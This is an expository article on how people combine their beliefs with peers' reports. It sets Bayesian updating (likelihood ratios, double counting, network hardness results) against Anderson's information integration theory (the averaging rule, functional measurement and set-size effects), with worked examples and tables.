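# Bayesian updating and information integration theory as accounts of learning from peers

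## A learner, a prior and reports from neighbours

Bayesian updating and information integration theory both describe how a person combines existing beliefs with new information. In Bayesian updating, which comes from probability theory, the learner starts with a probability for each possible answer to a question and multiplies it by a factor that measures how strongly the new evidence supports that answer. In information integration theory, the psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people give each piece of information a subjective value and combine the values by simple algebra, usually a weighted average.

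Either account can describe someone who studies evidence alone. Learning from other people is harder to describe, because their beliefs may have come from the same source as the learner's, or from the learner. Economists call this social learning. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines it as updating one's beliefs by watching what others do, seeing the results, or talking with them.

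### Two bags of chips

A learner faces a question with a fixed list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. The learner gives each answer a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities are the learner's belief distribution. It contains more information than a best guess, since someone 51 per cent sure of an answer and someone 99 per cent sure of it would both name that answer.

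A probability in this sense measures how strongly "a somewhat idealized person" believes a statement, in the words of the psychologist Ward Edwards in *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013, a reprint of a 1968 chapter). The person is idealised in that their probabilities for a full set of competing hypotheses add up to one. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reported an experiment in which five students at the University of Michigan set one lever for each of four hypotheses, and only one student tried to make the settings sum to one.

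The same report contains the example that researchers have used ever since, with small changes. Two bags each hold 100 poker chips. The red bag has 70 red chips and 30 blue ones, and the blue bag has 30 red and 70 blue. An experimenter picks a bag without revealing which, then draws chips from it one at a time, putting each chip back before drawing the next. The learner knows what both bags contain and has to judge which one the experimenter picked.

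Suppose the experimenter was equally likely to pick either bag. The learner's prior, meaning the belief distribution before the evidence, is then 0.5 for each. Out comes a red chip. A red chip has probability 0.7 if this is the red bag and 0.3 if it is the blue one, so the evidence is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. That number is the likelihood ratio. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, and Bayes' rule takes its simplest form when one writes it in odds:

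posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds are 7/3, or a probability of 0.7 for the red bag. This updated belief, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next chip. A second red chip raises the odds to 49/9, or a probability of 0.84. A blue chip multiplies the odds by 3/7, which cancels exactly one red chip.

As Edwards showed, the odds therefore depend only on the difference between the numbers of reds and blues. Four reds in four draws give odds of about 30 to 1 for the red bag, and 52 reds in 100 draws give the same odds, although that sample looks almost evenly split.

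Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural log odds, even odds are zero, each red chip adds about 0.85 and each blue chip subtracts the same amount. Log odds have no upper limit, whereas a probability can only get closer to 1 as evidence accumulates.

The prior odds need not be even. In Edwards's version, the experimenter chose the bag from a set of ten, with between three and seven of the red type. With three red bags in ten, the prior odds of a red bag are 3/7, and drawing a single red chip raises them to even.

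Multiplying in this way is valid only if the draws are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once one knows which bag it is, the earlier draws give no further information about the next. Putting the chips back after each draw guarantees this, but reports from other people are not guaranteed to meet the condition, because two people may have watched the same draw.

### What a neighbour can pass on

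In this literature, a neighbour is anyone whose reports or actions reach the learner. Suppose a neighbour called Ann starts from an even prior and privately draws three chips, two red and one blue. She could tell the learner what she drew, her best guess or her whole belief distribution, or she could let the learner see only her actions.

If Ann shows her chips, the learner can treat them as his own draws and multiply his odds by 7/3. He can also recognise raw evidence if he meets it again. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes a computer model in which simulated agents pass individual pieces of evidence to one another. Each agent keeps a list of the pieces it has already met, so a piece that arrives again by another route doesn't change its degree of belief. The agents also share one view of how the evidence bears on the hypothesis, so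 they disagree only when their lists differ.

Now suppose Ann says only "the red bag". She would have made the same guess after drawing three reds, which give a likelihood ratio of 12.7. A learner who knows that she drew three chips can still calculate a ratio for the guess. A majority of reds has probability 0.784 under the red bag and 0.216 under the blue, so the ratio is about 3.6. This is too high for the chips Ann actually drew and far too low for three reds. A learner who has no idea how many chips she drew cannot calculate a ratio. Numerical answers, such as a distance or a date, raise the same problem, because a single figure doesn't show how sure the person giving it is.

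A whole distribution fills that gap. Here the distribution is a single number, since 0.7 for the red bag implies 0.3 for the blue. The learner can recover Ann's likelihood ratio of 7/3 from it, provided he knows her prior. Had only three bags in ten been red, the same three chips would have taken Ann from 0.3 to 0.5, and her report of 0.5 would have been evidence for the red bag even though it sounds like no opinion. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) corrects for the prior with an updating rule in which the learner divides each neighbour's distribution by the prior that everyone shared, multiplies the results together, multiplies by the prior once and rescales. A distribution doesn't show which chips it is based on, however. If Ben also reports 0.7, he may have drawn three chips of his own or seen Ann's.

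Finally, the learner may see only that Ann bets on the red bag. Her bet depends on the stakes as well as her beliefs. If a correct bet on red pays three times as much as a correct bet on blue, Ann should bet on red even when she thinks red is only 30 per cent likely. Choices also depend on earlier choices, which matters more for groups.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes a queue of people who each draw three marbles privately and then announce "red" or "blue" in turn, with a reward for being right. The fourth person has drawn two blues and a red but has heard "red" three times. The first announcement alone outweighs that draw. The second is weaker evidence, because the second speaker may also have drawn two blues and been swayed by the first. The third, on Zollman's account, carries very little information.

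We can calculate this decline for the 70/30 bags if everyone starts from even odds, reasons by Bayes' rule and knows that the others do too. The first "red" multiplies the odds by 3.6. The second multiplies them by only about 1.5, because it rules out only a draw of three blues. After five announcements of "red" in a row, even a sixth person holding three blue chips should say "red", so announcements from the sixth onward carry no evidence, which is called an information cascade. If the same people had shown their chips instead, each would have given the others three more draws to learn from.

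The damage depends on how coarse the choice is. *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) surveys earlier work and reports that models with a continuum of actions typically result in learning. This is because someone who can choose how much to stake reveals more information than someone who can only pick a side.

### Networks and rounds

A network is a set of people and the links that determine who hears whom. In a complete network, everyone hears everyone. In a ring, each person has two neighbours. In a star, one person is linked to all the others, who are not linked to each other. A small-world network consists mostly of local clusters, with a few long links that make the distance between any two people short.

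Each person in the queue of marble-drawers speaks once. Most discussion is less orderly, and the usual model of it proceeds in rounds. Everyone starts with a belief based on private evidence. In each round, all the members tell their neighbours what they believe, then revise their beliefs in response to what they heard. In the simplest models that Zollman surveys, no new information arrives from outside after the start, and the rounds continue until the beliefs stop changing. Information travels one link per round, so a chip that somebody saw three links away takes three rounds to affect a person's belief.

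From the second round on, a neighbour's report may repeat information that came from the learner. Suppose Ann draws one red chip and Ben draws nothing. In the first round Ann declares 0.7, and Ben, who trusts her, moves from 0.5 to 0.7. In the second round Ben declares 0.7. If Ann treats this as new evidence, she moves to 0.84, though they have still seen only one chip between them. This mistake is called double counting.

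Avoiding it takes a great deal of reasoning. Zollman explains that a fully Bayesian member needs probabilities for every way the information might have been distributed across the group, for every declaration anyone might make and, if the links are unknown, for the shape of the network. Models of such people exist but are extremely difficult to build, so many researchers give their simulated people a simpler rule, such as siding with the majority of their neighbours or following the DeGroot rule, under which each member repeatedly replaces their opinion with a fixed weighted average of the neighbours' opinions.

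### How people ought to revise, and how they do

A normative account of learning describes how a learner *ought* to revise a belief, a descriptive account identifies a rule that predicts the answers people actually give, and a process account explains how the mind produces those answers. Much confusion about Bayes and Anderson comes from treating different kinds of account as competing answers to the same question.

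Bayes' rule primarily answers the normative question of how people should revise their opinions. Edwards called it "the formally optimal rule" for doing so. It follows from the definition of conditional probability and the requirement that probabilities add up to one, so anyone who accepts both is committed to it. Whether people follow the rule is a separate, empirical question. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* makes the same distinction, treating Bayesian inference as the standard and testing whether the brain conforms to it as a matter for experiment.

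Bayes' rule can be turned into a descriptive rule by giving the evidence and the prior adjustable weights on the log-odds scale, then finding the weights that best match people's answers. Edwards's group did something similar in 1965 to capture conservatism, the tendency to revise less than Bayes' rule requires. In their model, a person shrinks the likelihood ratio before multiplying it by the prior odds. The model fitted the answers as well as the scatter in the data allowed, but they called it "far too crude to be plausible" in Edwards's report. So a formula can predict people's answers without explaining how they reach them.

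Anderson built his theory to answer the descriptive question, and he also made claims about process. *Information Integration Theory* (Anderson, 2016) divides a judgment into three steps. The person first turns each stimulus into a value relevant to the task, then integrates the values into an internal response, then expresses that response, for instance as a mark on a rating scale. The values are the person's own, and the theory does not specify which values he or she ought to have.

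In one of Anderson's own examples, the peer is a spouse. Wives and husbands read about a child who had done some harm with a certain intent, and each privately judged how bad the action was. One spouse then received slightly damaging further information and the other moderately extenuating information. The couple talked it over and judged again in private, on the whole more leniently. Their conversations must have mixed evidence, guesses and opinions, but Anderson did not try to separate them. He treated the whole discussion as a single item with a single value for each spouse, and the ratings still formed the pattern one would expect if people add up damage and intent.

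The theory describes a messy exchange simply, and it doesn't need a correct answer to do so. There is no bag to open at the end and no correct degree of badness, so the theory can fit these couples' ratings perfectly without implying that either spouse was right to change their judgment. The fit also doesn't establish how the spouses reached their judgments. Anderson regards his algebraic rules as laws of the internal world, but he infers them from ratings, and more than one mechanism could produce ratings that add.

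The difference in aim goes back to how the two lines of research began. Edwards recalled that when his three-year contract with the US Air Force started, it was widely believed that people processed information well, but there was hardly any evidence, mostly because nobody had a formal model of how to do it properly. Bayes' theorem supplied one. The first subjects sat at an imaginary radar station and judged whether dots on a map meant an enemy attack, friendly activity, a meteor shower or an attempt to fool the system. The group later introduced the bags of chips, the simplest task of this kind it could devise. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) brought three such experiments to a wider readership. Anderson had meanwhile published a test of a model of opinion change in 1959 and a paper on impressions of other people in 1962. In a typical impression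 study, the subject reads a few adjectives describing an imaginary person and rates how likeable that person is. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) cites both papers in a review of nearly a hundred pages that sets the Bayesian experiments beside research that models judgments as weighted sums of cues.

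## Bayesian updating on what neighbours say

Under Bayes' rule, a learner treats a neighbour's report like any other evidence, such as a chip drawn from a bag, and asks how probable it would be under each hypothesis. The probability of drawing a particular chip follows from the contents of the bags, but the learner has to estimate the probability of a report from what he knows about the neighbour.

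### When neighbours show their evidence

Suppose the learner starts from even odds and draws one red chip. Ann shows him two reds and a blue that she drew from the same bag, and Ben shows him four reds and a blue. Nobody has seen anyone else's draws. On the log-odds scale the learner's own chip adds 0.85, Ann's three chips add 0.85 on balance, and Ben's five add 2.54. The total is 4.24, or odds of about 69 to 1 for the red bag:

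posterior log odds = prior log odds + own log likelihood ratio + Ann's + Ben's

The learner's own chip counts the same in this sum as one of Ben's, and the order in which the learner finds out about the chips makes no difference.

Bayesian updating also applies to the reasons neighbours give. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* measures the strength of an argument by its likelihood ratio. Suppose someone argues that a book is not in the library because the moon is made of cheese. The remark has the form of a counter-argument, but it is equally probable whether or not the book is there, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should not change their belief.

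Even bare guesses can be added up in this way, but only at the start. Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* that if each member holds a single private signal with two possible values, such as the colour of one chip, a member's first announcement of "red" reveals that signal. Each listener can then add up the neighbours' log likelihood ratios as if the neighbours had shown their chips.

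### How probable is this report?

More often the learner hears an opinion and doesn't know exactly what lies behind it. He then needs a likelihood for the report itself:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report, if the hypothesis is true) / P(report, if it is false)

Hahn, Harris and Corner write in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to judging arguments don't address the reliability of the source. The Bayesian approach accounts for reliability through this fraction.

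Suppose a witness says only "red". The learner thinks there is an even chance that the witness looked inside the bag and is telling the truth, and an even chance that she tossed a coin. The witness would then say "red" with probability 0.75 if the bag is red and 0.25 if it is blue, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the learner were sure that the witness had tossed a coin, the ratio would be 1.

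The learner can also use the report to judge whether the witness looked. If only three bags in ten are red, her report raises the probability that the bag is red from 0.3 to 0.56. It also lowers the probability that she looked, from 0.5 to 0.375, because a witness who looked would say "red" only 30% of the time, while one who tossed a coin would say it half the time. If a second witness of the same kind independently says "red", the probability that the bag is red rises to 0.79, and the probability that the first witness looked rises to 0.53.

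This kind of witness, who either reports the truth or answers at random, comes from a 2003 model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch compared the model with the way people revise their trust in a source and found support for it. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021) compared it with a rival Bayesian model by Erik Olsson. They found subtle differences in assumptions and behaviour, and important questions about the right standard remain unresolved. Two learners who both follow Bayes' rule can draw different conclusions from the same witness because they model her differently.

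When a neighbour reports a probability, the learner needs a likelihood for each number she might name. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, offer a simple set of likelihoods. Suppose the neighbour rounds her probability to the nearest tenth. If the hypothesis is true, the learner expects a report of 0.9 with probability 9/55, a report of 0.8 with probability 8/55, and so on down to zero. If it is false, these probabilities are reversed, so he expects a report of 0.9 with probability 1/55. The likelihood ratio for that report is therefore 9, which equals the odds the neighbour gave, so the learner can update by multiplying his odds by hers.

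Under this rule, a report of 0.5 changes nothing, and two people who agree should both become more confident. Two friends who are each 60 per cent sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should move to 69 per cent. A doctor who is 97 per cent sure of a dosage, and learns that an equally qualified colleague independently arrived at 96 per cent, should end up above 99 per cent. This high confidence is justified because the dosage is wrong only if both doctors made separate mistakes.

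Many likelihoods besides the one in the example lead to the same rule, including one for a cautious neighbour who seldom reports a probability far from 0.5. She reports 0.9 less often under both hypotheses, but by the same proportion, so the likelihood ratio is still 9.

Bias is different because it changes the ratio. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a basketball fan who habitually overrates the home team. If she would say 0.6 with no evidence, then a report of 0.6 from her leaves the learner's credence unchanged, and a report of 0.8 carries a ratio of about 2.7 instead of 4. If a pundit is dependably wrong, the learner inverts the ratio.

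### Recovering a neighbour's evidence

The fractions with 55 in them are based on an assumption about how a neighbour's reports track the truth. The learner can do better if he knows the neighbour's prior and trusts her to have applied Bayes' rule. He can then divide her posterior by her prior to find the strength of her evidence, as in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*.

A case with three possible answers shows why this is worth doing. The bag can now be red, blue or mixed, and a mixed bag has 50 chips of each colour. Everyone knows that 20 per cent of the experimenter's bags are red, 60 per cent are mixed and 20 per cent are blue. Ann privately draws two chips, both red, and tells the learner only her belief distribution. The learner has drawn one red chip himself.

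| | Red bag | Mixed bag | Blue bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Ann's report | 0.368 | 0.564 | 0.068 |
| Ann's report divided by the prior | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Learner's belief after his own chip | 0.280 | 0.600 | 0.120 |
| Learner's belief after using Ann's evidence | 0.460 | 0.503 | 0.036 |

Dividing Ann's report by the prior shows that her evidence favours the red bag over the mixed one by nearly two to one, even though she still thinks the mixed bag is the most probable. A learner who looked only at her favourite would wrongly take her report as evidence for the mixed bag. The third row is proportional to the chances of drawing two reds from each bag, which are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09. To get the last row, the learner multiplies the third row by the fourth and rescales the results to add up to one. He ends with the same beliefs as someone who had seen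 all three red chips. If he had multiplied his beliefs by Ann's report without dividing first, he would have counted the prior twice and put the mixed bag at 75 per cent.

The learner should divide a neighbour's reported odds by the neighbour's prior odds, even if he thinks that prior is mistaken. In the example with two kinds of bag, Ann might believe that seven in ten bags are red, while the learner has counted them and knows that three in ten are. Ann draws one red chip and reports a probability of 0.84 that her bag is red. Dividing her odds of 49/9 by her prior odds of 7/3 gives 7/3, the ratio for one red chip. Applying that ratio to the learner's own prior moves him from 0.3 to 0.5, which is still far from Ann's opinion even though he has accepted all of her evidence.

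Outside the laboratory, the prior is often common knowledge in a looser sense. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach, and all know that four days in five are sunny. A friend who puts the chance of sun at 0.8 therefore adds no new information. If two friends who have looked into it separately each say 0.9, someone who has heard nothing else should move from 0.8 to 0.95.

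The learner also has to apply the calculation to the right question. Suppose two people draw a coin that is either fair or biased two to one towards heads, and each gives heads a probability of 0.6. Multiplying their odds on heads gives a probability of 0.69, which is too high, because neither kind of coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time. Their evidence is about which coin they drew, so they should multiply their odds that it is biased. Each is 60 per cent sure that it is, so together they should be 69 per cent sure, which raises the probability of heads only slightly above 0.6. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on a proof by Franz Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

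### Two neighbours, one set of chips

Suppose Ann and Ben each start from an even prior, see three chips, and report a probability of 0.7 for the red bag. If they drew separately, the learner multiplies their odds, 7/3 by 7/3, and arrives at a probability of 0.84. If they watched the same three draws, both reports rest on the same evidence, so the right answer is 0.7.

Bayes' rule handles both situations if the learner considers how probable the second report is under each hypothesis, *given what Ann has already said*. If Ben saw the same chips as Ann, he was certain to say 0.7 whichever bag it was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his report adds nothing.

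When the evidence partly overlaps, the learner adds the two log likelihood ratios and subtracts the log likelihood ratio of the shared evidence. This correction can strengthen a conclusion as well as weaken it. If Ann and Ben have one chip in common and it was red, the learner subtracts 0.85 from 1.69 and returns to a probability of 0.7. If it was blue, he subtracts −0.85 and reaches a probability of 0.93, because the five chips must then have been four reds and a blue.

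A learner who doesn't know whether the chips were the same has to weigh both possibilities. If he considers them equally likely beforehand, the calculation gives 0.74, which is below the midpoint between 0.7 and 0.84. People always agree when they watched the same draws but often disagree when they drew separately, so their agreement raises the probability of a common source from 50 to 73 per cent.

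Conversation causes the same problem even when people have no draws in common. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person starts at 0.8 and two others start at 0.6 each, all on independent evidence. The two talk and both move to 0.69. If the first person then multiplies her opinion by both of their new ones, she reaches 0.95, although the evidence supports only 0.9, because she has counted each of them twice. She can correct this by raising each of their opinions to the power of one half before multiplying, so that the pair count as one. Multiplying belief distributions, each raised to a weight, and then rescaling is called log-linear pooling. The weights work here because the two opinions are perfectly coordinated. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles partial dependence in general. Whether people make any such correction is a question for experiments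 on learning from peers.

People who share the same evidence can still learn from each other's conclusions, because they may make different mistakes in interpreting it. If two diners divide the same restaurant bill in their heads and agree on the amount, each should become surer of it, because their slips in arithmetic are independent. Weather forecasting is a mixed case, because even a correct reading of the data leaves the outcome uncertain. Suppose two forecasters independently study the same data, and each is 75 per cent sure that the data justify a 60 per cent chance of rain and otherwise thinks they justify 40 per cent. Each reports a 55 per cent chance. Their agreement is evidence about how to read the data, so each should become 90 per cent sure of the higher reading and raise the forecast to 58 per cent. A forecaster who ignored her colleague would stay at 55 per cent, and one who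 treated the colleague's report as fresh evidence about the rain would move to about 60 per cent.

### Who heard what from whom

To work out what information two neighbours share, the learner has to know where each of them got it. In a network, that means tracing each report back through everyone who contributed to it.

A Bayesian learner needs many probabilities even before anyone passes anything on. Easwaran and colleagues consider a learner interested in two yes-or-no questions. If he has one neighbour whose probabilities come in multiples of 0.25, he needs probabilities for 140 combinations of facts and opinions. The number rises to more than 300,000 if he has two neighbours whose probabilities come in tenths.

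Links between the neighbours create a further difficulty, because reports can blend sources that the learner can't separate. Hazła and colleagues give a small example. The learner hears Ann and Ben, Ann hears Cleo and Dan, and Ben hears Dan and Eve. Suppose Cleo, Dan and Eve draw two chips each and the others draw none. After listening to their sources, Ann and Ben both report 0.84, from which the learner can infer that each has heard of two more reds than blues.

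Dan's chips are in both reports, but the learner doesn't know what they were. Dan may have drawn two reds while Cleo and Eve each drew one chip of each colour, so that reds lead by two overall. Or Cleo and Eve may have drawn two reds each while Dan drew one of each colour, so that reds lead by four. The learner must calculate the probability of each case under each hypothesis, then add the two cases together. The resulting likelihood ratio is 9.7, which gives a probability of 0.91. Multiplying Ann's odds by Ben's would have given 0.97. A direct link from Dan to the learner would remove the problem, because the learner could then subtract Dan's chips once.

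Hazła and colleagues describe a general method that works in the same way. The learner lists every combination of private signals the group could hold. For each combination, he works out what every neighbour would have said, and he strikes out the combinations that conflict with what they did say. To work out what a neighbour would have said in a later round, he has to simulate her striking out combinations too, based on what her own neighbours would have said. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the group. When signals have two possible values, the bound on it roughly quadruples with each new member.

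Hazła and colleagues proved that exact inference is NP-hard, so even a cleverer method that avoids the list would probably be slow. A fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve thousands of well-studied problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Inference is already this hard by the second round of exchange, whether members announce their best guesses or their full beliefs.

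For best guesses, the proof encodes a known puzzle as a conversation. The puzzle is to find the smallest number of points one can mark in a diagram of points joined by lines so that every line touches a marked point. In the corresponding network, one group of people stands for the points, and each holds a private signal. A second group stands for the lines. Each of them hears the two people at the ends of a line and says "yes" if at least one holds a positive signal. A final listener hears "yes" from everyone in the second group, so she knows that every line has a positive signal at one or both ends. How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on the minimum number of positive signals required, and she has to solve the puzzle to find that number.

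The network also contains one more person, whose evidence should make the listener almost certain of one answer if a small set of points suffices, and almost certain of the opposite answer if it doesn't. Rough approximation is therefore as hard as exact calculation, because she can't tell even which of the two answers to favour.

*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, a later paper by the same group (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018), strengthens the result for best guesses. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The paper builds its networks from a fixed set of at most fifty kinds of private signal, which addresses the suspicion that the hardness comes from extremely strong signals.

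Both results concern the worst case. The 2017 proof uses specially constructed networks and combinations of signals that almost never occur, and its authors do not claim that such cases are common. Exact inference is still possible in a committee of five, where a computer can go through the list. But the theorem does rule out a fast method that works for every network, unless those thousands of well-studied problems also have fast methods.

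Some kinds of network are easy however large they grow. Hazła and colleagues identify several:

- In a transitive network, the learner directly hears everyone who influences the people he hears. A complete network is one example. He can consider each neighbour's possible signals separately, and the work grows only with the square of the group's size.
- In a rooted tree, reports travel in one direction and each person's information reaches the learner by a single path. He adds up the changes in his neighbours' log odds from one round to the next, and nothing arrives twice.
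- If only a limited number of people can influence any one member, directly or indirectly, the list of combinations stays short even when the organisation as a whole is huge.

Hązła and colleagues note that the calculations are also fast in any network when signals follow a bell curve and members reveal their full beliefs.

Learning can be hard even in a simple network, because a single piece of evidence can be hard to interpret. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves that choosing the best action by Bayes' rule is intractable in general whenever no one action is best in every state of the world, and that this can happen even with few actions, states and signals. To keep the learner's task manageable, modellers usually limit what she remembers. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) contrasts the fully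 Bayesian learner, who remembers everything she has observed and heard, with the standard simplified learner, who combines her neighbours' latest beliefs and applies Bayes' rule only to her own new evidence.

### The objection that a Bayesian model can fit anything

One objection to Bayesian models as descriptions of real people is that the modeller can choose a likelihood for each neighbour to fit any response. Suppose someone at 0.5 hears Ann say 0.7 and moves to 0.9. A Bayesian can say that he thinks Ann is reliable but too cautious. If he stays at 0.5, he must think she is guessing, and if he drops to 0.3, he must think she is dependably wrong. In each case, the modeller can divide the person's posterior odds by his prior odds and call the result his likelihood ratio. Because the model could fit any response, the observed response doesn't support it. The modeller can also choose between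 rival models of a witness, which makes the account even more flexible.

We think the complaint is right about a single response explained after the fact. A descriptive model avoids it by fixing its assumptions before subjects respond. Edwards could describe his subjects' revisions as too small only because the contents of the bags of chips had fixed the likelihood ratio before anyone answered. An experimenter can also fix the likelihood ratio for neighbours' reports by telling the subject how many chips each neighbour drew and whether any draws were shared. Subjects may not believe what they are told, though, and someone who suspects a trick has reason to revise less.

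An experimenter who can't set the prior and likelihoods herself can estimate them from data other than the answers she wants to explain. She can ask people for their prior and for how probable they would find each report if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, then predict their revisions without fitting any parameters. Or she can fit one weight for each neighbour to half the answers and test the weights on the other half.

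Bayesian updating rules out some behaviour even when the modeller can choose the likelihoods freely. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of Ann's possible reports must add up to one, so if some reports would raise the learner's belief in the red bag, others must lower it. No choice of likelihoods fits a learner who expects to become more confident in the red bag whatever Ann says. Particular models rule out more. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, trust in a source who makes an improbable claim should first fall and then recover as others confirm the claim, and people might easily have behaved otherwise.

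These defences are much weaker for ordinary conversation, in which nobody has recorded a prior or a likelihood. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that the likelihoods always exist. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university may take her opinion seriously, but he can hardly have held prior probabilities for what a stranger would think. In that case there are no likelihoods to measure, and a modeller of the meeting has to supply them.

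## Information integration theory

Anderson's theory can describe how a listener uses a stranger's opinion without any likelihoods. The listener only has to place the opinion on a scale and decide how much weight to give it. An experimenter cannot observe the opinion's position on the scale or its weight, so Anderson needed a way to infer both from people's judgments.

### Valuation, integration and response

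*The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change* (Huang, 2020) illustrates the theory's three steps (valuation, integration and response) with a person who reads two messages about college tuition. One message calls for a 50 per cent increase and the other for 15 per cent. In valuation, she might take the first to mean 40 per cent and the second 30. In integration, she averages these to 35, if both messages count equally and she ignores her earlier opinion. In response, she says 30, if she tends to lower her answers by five points.

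An observer sees the 50, the 15 and the final 30. The other three numbers are in the reader's head, and some other values would have produced the same answer. For instance, she might have valued the messages at 50 and 20, which also average 35. The observer can therefore learn almost nothing from one answer about how she reached it.

Valuation gives each item a scale value, which is its position on the dimension of judgment, and a weight, which is how much it counts. An item may have a high weight because it is relevant, informative or from a credible source. The person's initial impression also has a value, which is the judgment they would give before hearing anything, and a weight, which measures how strongly that judgment resists change.

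### The averaging rule

People could combine values in several ways, and Anderson found adding and multiplying rules in some tasks. The rule he found most often was averaging:

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

R is the judgment, s₀ and w₀ are the value and weight of the initial impression, and the other terms are the values and weights of the n items.

Suppose a learner thinks a used car is worth $500, and this initial impression has a weight of 2. Ann says $600 and Ben says $800, and each report has a weight of 1. The new judgment is (2 × 500 + 600 + 800) / 4, or $600. The initial impression has half the total weight and each report has a quarter. Doubling all the weights would not change the judgment, because these shares would stay the same.

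The learner can also apply the rule one report at a time:

new judgment = old judgment + (weight of new item / total weight, including the new item) × (value of new item − old judgment)

Ann's report has a third of the total weight when it arrives, so it moves the learner's judgment a third of the way from $500 to $600, to about $533. Ben's report then moves it a quarter of the way from there to $800, to $600. If Ben had spoken first, his report would have moved the judgment to $600, and Ann's would have appeared to have no effect. The final judgment is the same in either order, provided the order doesn't affect the weights.

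A judgment formed this way always lies between the lowest and highest values that went into it. If Ann and Ben had both said $500, the learner would have stayed at $500, but the weight behind the judgment would have risen from 2 to 4, so the next report would have moved it less.

### Parallel lines

Anderson tested the rule, whose values and weights are all hidden, with factorial designs, which pair every version of one item with every version of another. Suppose subjects use two adjectives to rate a person's likeability from 0 to 20. They start from a neutral impression of 10, and the adjectives have values of 4, 10 or 16. The table shows the ratings that the averaging rule predicts when every weight is 1, and when the weight of the unfavourable adjectives, those with a value of 4, is raised to 2.

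| Value of first adjective | Equal weights, second adjective 4 | Equal weights, second adjective 16 | Unfavourable weighted double, second adjective 4 | Unfavourable weighted double, second adjective 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| 16 | 10 | 14 | 8.5 | 14 |

With equal weights, changing the second adjective from 4 to 16 raises the rating by 4 points in every row, so a graph with one line for each row shows parallel lines. The lines are parallel because the denominator is the same in every cell, so subtracting one row from another cancels the second adjective's term and leaves only the difference between the two first adjectives.

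In general, by Anderson's parallelism theorem, the lines will be parallel if people add, or average with the same weight for every version of an item, and if their ratings are a linear function of the internal response. Parallel lines in real data therefore support the integration rule and the rating scale together. They also let the experimenter measure the hidden values. In the equal-weight case, the row averages of 8, 10 and 12 are evenly spaced, as are the hidden values of 4, 10 and 16. Anderson called this method functional measurement, because the rule that combines the values also supplies the scale for measuring them.

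The inference is not conclusive, since a distorted rating scale could in principle cancel out a departure from the rule. Lines that aren't parallel are harder to interpret. In the right half of the table, the subjects still average, but changing the second adjective raises the rating by 3.3 points in the top row and 5.5 in the bottom row. Subjects who weighted everything equally but were reluctant to use the low end of the scale could produce a similar pattern.

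### Averaging against adding

Adding and equal-weight averaging both produce parallel lines, so telling them apart takes a different experiment, such as adding the same mild adjective to two different descriptions. With the numbers above, a person described by one adjective worth 16 gets a rating of 13. Adding an adjective worth 12 lowers the rating to 12.7, because it is less favourable than the impression so far. A person described by one adjective worth 4 gets a rating of 7, and adding the same mild adjective raises it to 8.7. Under an adding rule, the mild adjective would move both ratings in the same direction. The test still works if the rating scale is stretched or squeezed, because that doesn't change which of two ratings is higher.

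In *Averaging processes in ratings*, subjects rated how desirable it would be to shop at each of a series of stores. Neutral information made their ratings less extreme, whether the researchers added it to favourable or unfavourable information. An adding rule predicts no change, because a neutral item adds zero to the total.

### More items, more extreme judgments

People generally give more extreme ratings when they receive more items of the same value, a result known as the set-size effect. The averaging rule seems at first to predict otherwise. If five acquaintances describe someone with equally favourable adjectives, the average is no higher than the value of any one adjective.

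The initial impression explains it. With k items of value s and weight w, the rule becomes:

R = (w₀s₀ + kws) / (w₀ + kw)

If the judgment starts at a neutral 10 with a weight of 1, one adjective worth 16 raises it to 13, two raise it to 14 and six raise it to about 15.1. Each new adjective reduces the relative weight of the starting point, so the judgment approaches 16 but never passes it. Under an adding rule, it would keep rising past 16.

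Kaplan (1970), in *Forming impressions of personality*, tested this explanation by looking for people with different initial impressions. He asked 600 male students to spend seven minutes writing down words that could describe other people's behaviour. From these he selected 18 students who had written mostly positive words and 18 who had written mostly negative ones. They then rated imaginary people described by between one and six adjectives, and were told that each adjective came from a different acquaintance. These were the average ratings for favourable adjectives, converted to a scale from 0 to 70:

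| Number of adjectives | Students with positive initial impressions | Students with negative initial impressions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.61 | 53.95 | 4.66 |
| 2 | 61.16 | 56.20 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 62.60 | 59.40 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 64.61 | 60.52 | 4.09 |
| 6 | 66.72 | 62.42 | 4.30 |

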